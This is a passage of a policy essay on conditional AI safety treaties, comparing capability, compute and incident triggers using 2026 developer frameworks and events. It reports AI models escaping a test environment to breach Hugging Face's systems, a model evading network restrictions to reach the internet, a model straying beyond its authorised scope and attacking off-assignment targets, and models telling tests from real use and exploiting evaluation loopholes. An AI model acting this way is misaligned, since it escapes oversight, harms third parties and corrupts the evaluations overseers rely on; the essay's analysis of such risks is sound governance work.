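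Anthropic introduced the stronger protections against misuse and theft that its policy promised. At level 2, it had trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need level 3 protections, but that the company began building them early because later models might. They were ready when Claude Opus 4 was, so Anthropic never had to act on its promise to pause.

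OpenAI took a similar approach two months later. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "high" biological and chemical capability as the ability to give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. A model at that level must have strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025 treats ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, as having high capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that much help, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution and released the system.

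The first "high" cyber rating followed in February 2026, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A model reaches this threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework also requires safeguards before OpenAI's own staff use such a model on a large scale, both against malicious users and against harmful actions by the model itself. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex System Card, the rating was again a precaution, and OpenAI released the model.

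All three declarations came before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous, which is how a cautious commitment should work. The conditional AI safety treaty does not specify what happens when an institute can neither clear a model nor prove it dangerous. States could settle this by copying Anthropic's wording almost unchanged, so that the safeguards apply until the developer has established that the model is well short of the threshold.

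However, these declarations demanded little of the companies, which had prepared their safeguards in advance and could still release their models. The three cases don't show whether a developer would make the same finding, on the same evidence, if it meant stopping work. The public record also contains only the declarations that companies chose to make, so it would miss any company that passed a threshold without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet.

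### The first "critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessment.

Under the framework, a model is critical in this category if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

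OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model had already seen material from the test, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

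This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had offered for its "high" ratings, but the decision still required judgement because OpenAI did not publish how many critical systems count as "many". One browser and one operating system do not obviously qualify.

OpenAI's commitments depended on which version of its framework applied. Under the 2023 version, it could develop a model further only if the model's grade after safeguards was "high" or below. The second version replaced that rule on 15 April 2025. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model rated "critical" for cyber capability until the company has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The safeguards must then sufficiently reduce the risk both during development and after release.

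The 2025 rule was almost certainly the one in force when Astra reached the threshold. When OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Its August and September announcements repeat the 2025 definition of critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI had expected to finish an update before any of its models became critical, but Astra reached the threshold before it did.

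OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and continued the rest under monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it reported that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and that a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

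Whether this complied with the rule depends on how the requirements of 7 August are interpreted. If they counted as the standard for critical models, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began, but if they were interim measures, OpenAI should have stopped everything. None of its three announcements mentions the halt rule, so an outsider can defend either reading. Two governments bound by the same words would probably choose different readings, particularly if one was a year behind the other.

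OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and acknowledged the critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden cyber requests and added monitors that could stop a suspicious task. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

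In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. It concluded that the safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not say what failure rate would have led it to conclude otherwise.

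### Anthropic's change of policy

Six months before Astra's release, Anthropic had dropped the most demanding commitment in its own policy, which was to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. Williams and Freund explain the change, made in version 3.0 and in force from 24 February 2026, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of these reports. The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

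Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that a company pausing alone could fall behind its rivals. The second was that the old policy created a perverse incentive. If declaring a threshold reached obliges a company to take very burdensome measures, the company has a reason not to declare it.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, led the rewrite and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. But he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

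Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had not presented the policy this way. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Another reader cited Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments as evidence that his position had changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asked how much it had benefited from people who took its promises seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's post that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

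Karnofsky may well be right about the text, but a promise that a developer can rewrite is only a statement of its present intentions, and no government should slow its own projects because of one. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base a treaty on his earlier work, though his reasons concern a company acting alone. An agreement that bound Anthropic's main rivals would largely remove the worry about competition. It would not reduce the incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached. Governments would have that incentive too, and they could more easily keep test results secret.

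Anthropic has continued to amend the policy. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

### Revisions as the thresholds approached

The timing of these changes could suggest that companies weaken their rules just before the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4, and the Effective Altruism Forum post accused it of softening its commitments as the threshold came near. OpenAI published its second framework three months before its first "high" declaration. There it described itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. It began another revision when Astra approached the critical level.

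OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion as a trigger. OpenAI decided that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities as closely as biological and chemical ones, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

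Developers changed the duties attached to their thresholds more than the thresholds themselves. OpenAI kept the same definition of critical cyber capability from April 2025 and declared that Astra met it. But Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause, and OpenAI replaced a limit based on a model's grade with a halt that lasts until the company has specified its own standards. Some changes made the rules stricter. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, where it had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

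Timing alone can't show why a developer changed a threshold, because a developer learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. States would learn in the same way and would want to amend their agreement for good reasons as well as bad ones. They could allow amendments but judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, so that nobody could rewrite a duty to suit a model already being tested.

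### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or stopped some of their work in 2026, but a capability threshold was only one of the causes.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed each type of work when it judged it safe. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's August post gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as background to this pause, but *Path to Astra* links the pause to the incident.

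The finding of 7 August led OpenAI to separately pause Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements. Axios suggested in *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August while the company set higher standards for the model's training environment. Both the incident and the finding contributed to that delay.

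Anthropic did not follow with a similar pause. It claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also observed that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). It has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

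OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a different reason. Reuters relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This finding concerns how the model tends to behave. A capability threshold alone would not explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released a model at the critical level.

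OpenAI now makes more of its work depend on routine checks. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It accepted that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power were still an aspiration. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

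Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said this was a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher standard and denied that any specific incident or concern had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

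| Developer and action | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts model use in its research clusters | From July 2026 | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Mainly the July incident |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work below its new security standard | From 7 August | Capability finding |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Incident and capability finding |
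| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days from September | Incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September, still held back in November | Behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic delays initial training of its next model | November to January at the earliest | A decision to raise its safety standard |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | A decision to let safety measures catch up |

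These cases support the view that developers keep a promise to add safeguards more readily than a promise to stop. All four threshold declarations led to new or stronger safeguards, and all four ended in a release. Only the critical rating led to a halt, and that halt covered only part of the work. The September incident led to a much broader halt than the capability finding had.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Even with that burden, a company can continue to train and sell its models, whereas a pause may let a rival overtake it. People Matters reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage when it described its September pause two months later. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια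 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI had decided to pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

Both companies now want common rules. OpenAI has proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, but it has left open how this would be enforced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. This would impose on every developer a duty similar to the pledge to pause that Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the standard that Anthropic wants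 others to match "woefully inadequate".

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay show that companies will sometimes give up revenue or time without an outside order. But the companies chose when to stop, and they decide when to resume. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. A treaty could not leave that judgement to the party that had stopped, because its rivals could not tell whether it had met the conditions for resuming or relaxed them.

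## Choosing a trigger that states can share

A rival can judge whether a pause is due only if the agreement ties the pause to something the rival can recognise. While a company can choose a trigger that suits its own models and change it later, governments need one that both sides will interpret the same way, even when doing so would disadvantage one of them.

A trigger that rival states can share must meet five conditions. The states must fear the same outcome, because a government that hopes to gain from a capability has little reason to stop short of it. They must be able to define the trigger precisely enough to agree beforehand on what counts as meeting it. Outsiders must be able to tell whether it has been met without relying on the developer's word. It must be hard to game, both for a developer that wants to stay below it and for a rival that wants it declared. It must fire early enough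 for safeguards to be in place before the harm occurs.

Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires cover only part of what states need in a shared trigger. His demand for a testable description helps define the trigger, but half the parties may still want a capability that is dangerous and testable.

Capability triggers also have a weakness that has grown since he wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. An honest developer could therefore report that a model is below a trigger when it has in fact crossed it, and a dishonest developer could get the same result by deliberately testing less thoroughly.

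### Weapons advice for novices

Karnofsky's tripwire for novices covers the danger that states are most likely to fear in common. A government with a weapons programme already employs experts, so it gains almost nothing from a model that can guide a novice. But a terrorist's pathogen could kill its citizens wherever the attack began.

Two statements, neither binding on any government, suggest that experts in rival countries see it this way. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, issued a joint statement on biosecurity with a Chinese arms control association (NTI, 2026). They agreed that nobody should create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, and called for national and international frameworks against it. The scientists at the London dialogue in April 2026 described the spread of AI-driven cyberattacks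 and biological misuse as a threat common to all countries, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

Researchers have also run something close to the laboratory study that Karnofsky described. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

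Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help a little with parts of the work. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent, just short of statistical significance), and as a group they got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

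One of the senior authors is Luca Righetti, who had argued for trials that would persuade policymakers to accept a pause. Whether this one should have led to a pause depends on how a treaty worded its trigger:

- A rule that fired when a trial proved a significant benefit would not have fired.
- A rule that fired unless a trial could exclude a doubling of success would have fired, since the plausible range extends to 2.62.
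- A rule based on Karnofsky's illustrative 10 percent chance of success would have turned on four people, because eight successes out of 77 would have exceeded it.

Negotiators would also have to agree on the trial's size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the much lower rates they found, their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

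The result is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling anything, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, only 29 used the right pieces and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit.

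SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Models already help novices a lot with work done entirely at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

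The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time the companies had newer models. If a treaty required trial results before safeguards applied, those results would always describe older models. States could avoid this delay by using cheaper, computer-based tests as the trigger. A strong result from a model would bring in the safeguards, and a developer who thought them unnecessary could then pay for a laboratory trial to show that novices still fail. This approach would require safeguards more often than necessary, but it would bring them in on time.

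Outsiders can run both kinds of test if developers let them use a model without its filters. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab whose aims include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese official could reasonably question the lab's independence, since the companies it tests may provide two-thirds of its money.

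### Help for state programmes

In two of the six tripwires, the threat is a "moderately resourced" state programme. Karnofsky's tripwire for advanced weapons is AI that would let several such programmes build and use weapons of mass destruction at least as well as the leading experts of 2023 could have with ample funding. His tripwire for broad cyber operations is AI that would make such a programme as capable as the best intelligence services at remote technical work, especially stealing model weights or disabling infrastructure on a large scale.

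A government that accepted either trigger would pledge to restrict something its own services might want. The United States and China would sacrifice less than countries further behind, because they have much less to gain from reaching the top level. For them, the pledge would mostly prevent others from catching up, so a middle power that accepted it would be agreeing to stay behind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similarly unequal bargain, and many governments resent it.

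The safeguards wouldn't remove the problem between the two leaders either. Karnofsky wants protection strong enough to stop state-backed groups from stealing a model or jailbreaking it. That would keep foreign intelligence services out, but the developer's own government could still use the model. Beijing would see a tightly secured American model that had crossed the cyber tripwire as an American weapon. A treaty would have to restrict government use too, and intelligence services would resist that more than any company resists a rule on releases.

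The weapons tripwire is easier to accept because international conventions already prohibit biological and chemical weapons. A state that complies with those conventions would give up nothing by agreeing to the tripwire. Yet some states may want AI's help with such weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed a September 2026 Anthropic report before its release, described its biological cases as state-sponsored. The Greek site Enikos, citing another New York Times article, says the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. It also quotes Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, who considers the effect of models such as Claude on present biological risk "relatively limited".

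Testing for this tripwire is harder than testing for the novice one. Karnofsky would recruit people with about as much expertise as a second-tier weapons programme has and see whether a model let them do work that normally requires the best experts. His precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A government could run such a test in secret, but sharing the details with a rival would reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest and how to get past them.

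No comparable ban covers cyber espionage, which many governments practise. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used its coding tool both to plan break-ins and to carry them out. They attacked about thirty targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. If it was right, one of the two states that a treaty cannot do without was already using AI in roughly the way the tripwire is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) again lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the users whose cyber operations it disrupted.

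The cyber tripwire is also hard to define because the best intelligence services keep their abilities secret, so outsiders can't tell when a model has matched them. A fixed simulation would be a better yardstick. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had put an early version of GPT-6 Astra through simulated attacks with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

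Two governments could agree on a simulation like this without revealing what their own services can do. However, the figure depends on both whether a model can carry out the attack and whether it chooses to, so a more obedient model of equal skill would score lower. A test for a cyber trigger should therefore instruct the model to attack.

### Finding software flaws

Karnofsky's narrower cyber tripwire is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws. Much of the world runs the same browsers and operating systems, so a sudden flood of such flaws would expose every government and also give each one new ways into its rivals' computers. Defenders need the same capability to find and repair flaws.

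This trigger is fairly easy to define. Governments could replace "dramatically" with a multiple, and researchers could count the serious flaws that a team finds each month with and without the model. Karnofsky's limit eval is similar and gives vulnerability researchers early access to a model. Other experts can confirm that a reported flaw is real without seeing the model that found it, but they can't count the flaws that a government keeps secret.

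Existing models already meet this trigger. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because it could discover and exploit unknown flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). OpenAI gave Astra its critical rating less than five months later. If states signed an agreement now, its duty would apply to these models from the first day, and the governments whose companies own them would know exactly what they were giving up. Conditional agreements are attractive largely because governments don't yet know this when they sign.

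### Persuasion

The persuasion tripwire is AI that dramatically increases the effect per dollar of professional persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the kind of contest that could test for it, with 18,978 text conversations across four experiments.

On questions of British policy, AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so AI's advantage per pound spent on the conversations was probably much larger.

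That result suggests the tripwire has been crossed, but other results from the same study suggest it has not. When the researchers restricted AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to give. The participants had also signed up for a study, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to chat for a quarter of an hour. Governments could therefore cite different results from the same study to argue for or against declaring the trigger met.

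The models included ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use. If they crossed the tripwire, no safeguards followed. By then OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list of triggers.

Even with better measurement, persuasion wouldn't work as a trigger between states. Governments fear foreign propaganda while producing their own, and democracies and one-party states disagree about which political persuasion is legitimate. An if-then commitment also has to specify a response, and nobody has agreed on one for persuasion. Karnofsky is unsure, and suggests that the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use a persuasive model, so that people willing to break the rules have no special advantage.

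### AI that does AI research

Karnofsky defines his last tripwire in two ways. The first is a model that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost. The second is AI, by any means, making capabilities improve dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. He estimated that the leading teams had at most a few hundred people each. Automating their work could be like adding hundreds of thousands of researchers, and later models might improve much faster still.

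Rival governments share a fear of AI that its developers can't control, but they also have a strong reason to ignore it. Karnofsky warns that a country a few months ahead could soon have vastly more capable models than anyone else. Each government would therefore want to cross the threshold first and fear its rival doing so.

The best-known measurement of how much AI research is led by AI would be hard for outsiders to check. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though humans still supervise that work. Anthropic decided what counts as leading, drew the tasks from its own records and, as it acknowledged, used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat any of these steps unless the company gives them access.

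Even an honest figure would be a poor trigger, because the share of work that a model leads doesn't show how much faster research is going. If the remaining tasks are the slow ones, a high share may bring only a small gain in speed.

Giving the figure legal consequences would also change companies' incentives. A high number may now impress customers and investors, but under a treaty it could stop the company's work. Managers could lower it without lying by formally putting a human researcher in charge of more tasks, and a rival government would suspect them of doing this even if they had not. The speed of the rise is also a problem, because a treaty body that met once a year could have seen 1 percent at one meeting and well over 26 percent at the next.

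Some measures don't depend on the developer's records. Public institutes could give models standard research tasks, such as those in RE-Bench, one of several early tests Karnofsky mentions. He notes that realistic research tasks may take months to judge. Outsiders could also track how quickly models improve and compare the rate with that of 2022–2024, but they would see only the models companies chose to show them. A company or ministry that had automated its research might keep its best models for itself. Until inspectors can see inside such projects, governments shouldn't tie a duty to stop to this trigger.

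### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold avoids arguments about what a model can do. AI chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments might be able to detect large amounts of computing power and withhold it. States can also agree on a threshold without either side describing its own ambitions as a danger. But the limit is most restrictive for whichever country has the most chips.

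Governments and researchers have proposed very different levels. Miotti and Wasil propose 10²¹ FLOP, while PauseAI and the European Union use 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues list two treaty proposals between these levels, by Tolga Bilge at 10²³ and by Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴. The duties also differ. The European Union applies additional rules to models above its level. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would prohibit them altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the level at which President Biden's order required only reports.

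Any computing threshold that governments choose will become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, training that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency triples each year, in two years the capability will take 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European threshold of 10²⁵. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will take 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer could reach it while staying well below the threshold.

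The table shows how long each threshold would keep catching that capability if nobody revised the threshold. Both growth rates are assumptions, and real progress would be less regular.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposed or used by | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | European Union; PauseAI | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 6.3 | 3.9 |
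| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 10.5 | 6.4 |

A low threshold lasts longer but covers many harmless models from the start. The alternative is to revise the threshold often. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. Between annual meetings, the computing needed for a given capability would fall to a third or a sixth of its earlier level, so the parties would have to set the threshold that far below the level that worries them. With a review every two months, the fall would be about 17 percent at the slower rate and 26 percent at the faster one. Each time the threshold was lowered, the treaty would cover more companies, so their governments would have a reason to delay the change. The European Union lets its AI Office adjust the threshold, but rival states would find it much harder to give that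 power to a common body.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count that computing power. If it is left out, developers can shift their effort to it.

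Some dangerous models may not need much computing power. The Hindustan Times describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. According to the newspaper, a relatively lightweight model trained on detailed biological data can do this. A treaty that used compute as its only trigger would direct inspectors to the largest general models and miss a small one built for biology.

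These faults matter less if the threshold only decides which models public institutes examine, as it does in the conditional AI safety treaty. If a model is wrongly included, its developer goes through some unnecessary testing, and governments can cover small biological models with a separate rule. A duty to halt would need better evidence than the size of a training run.

### Incidents

An incident trigger activates a duty after something has gone wrong, for example when a model escapes from a test environment or takes part in an attack. Governments can define the trigger by the incident's effects, such as systems breached, money lost or people hurt, without predicting what a model might do. People outside the developer can also have evidence of the incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, evidence of the intrusion was on another company's computers.

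People have stopped work after incidents when forecasts had not led them to. OpenAI's broadest halts in 2026 followed incidents, while its finding that Astra was critical stopped only part of the work on that model. Governments may well behave the same way, because a minister can more easily defend an expensive pause after a break-in than after a test score.

An agreement triggered by an incident takes effect too late to protect the victims of that incident. That may be tolerable when small harms come before large ones, as they often do in computer security. It would not help against an engineered pandemic, because the first clear incident could be the catastrophe itself.

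Incidents are also easier to see than to attribute. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the victims might have noticed the intruders, but Anthropic had the records that showed how much of the work its model had done. A government could blame an ordinary attack on a rival's AI, or use the rival's publicly available model to stage an attack. If every reported incident led to a halt, developers would report fewer incidents. An agreement could reduce the temptation to hide them by requiring developers to report near misses promptly, without penalizing them for it, and reserving halts for serious harm or concealment.

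### Which triggers survive

Shared fear should count for more than the other four tests. Better evaluations and inspections can make a trigger clearer or harder to evade, but they can't make a government want to hold back a capability it expects to gain from. On that basis, the best choice is to combine a compute threshold, with a separate rule for biological models, to determine which models are tested, and the novice weapons tripwire to require safeguards or a pause. Incident triggers would be added to catch some of what the tests missed.

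That combination leaves a serious gap because it deals mainly with terrorists and accidents. Rival governments have most reason to fear each other's automated AI research, which has one of the weakest triggers. The grades below are judgements based on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Trigger | Shared fear | Definition | Outside observation | Hard to game | Early enough | Does it survive? |
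|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice for novices | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair, if cheap tests come first | Yes, as the main capability trigger; governments gain almost nothing from crossing it |
| Advanced state weapons programmes | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair | Only as a supplement to existing weapons bans; rivals can't safely share the tests |
| Broad cyber operations | Weak | Fair, with a fixed simulation | Fair | Weak | Weak | Not in an open treaty; possibly between leading powers that want to stop others catching up |
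| Discovery of software flaws | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Only for duties that start at once, since some models may already have crossed it |
| Persuasion | Weak | Weak | Strong | Fair | Weak | No; governments agree on neither the harm nor the remedy |
| Automated AI research | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Uncertain | Not while developers measure it themselves |
| Training compute | Neutral | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong, if revised often | Yes, to select models for testing; too crude to justify a halt |
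| Incidents | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Yes, as a backstop for harms that start small |

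## Deciding that the trigger has been reached

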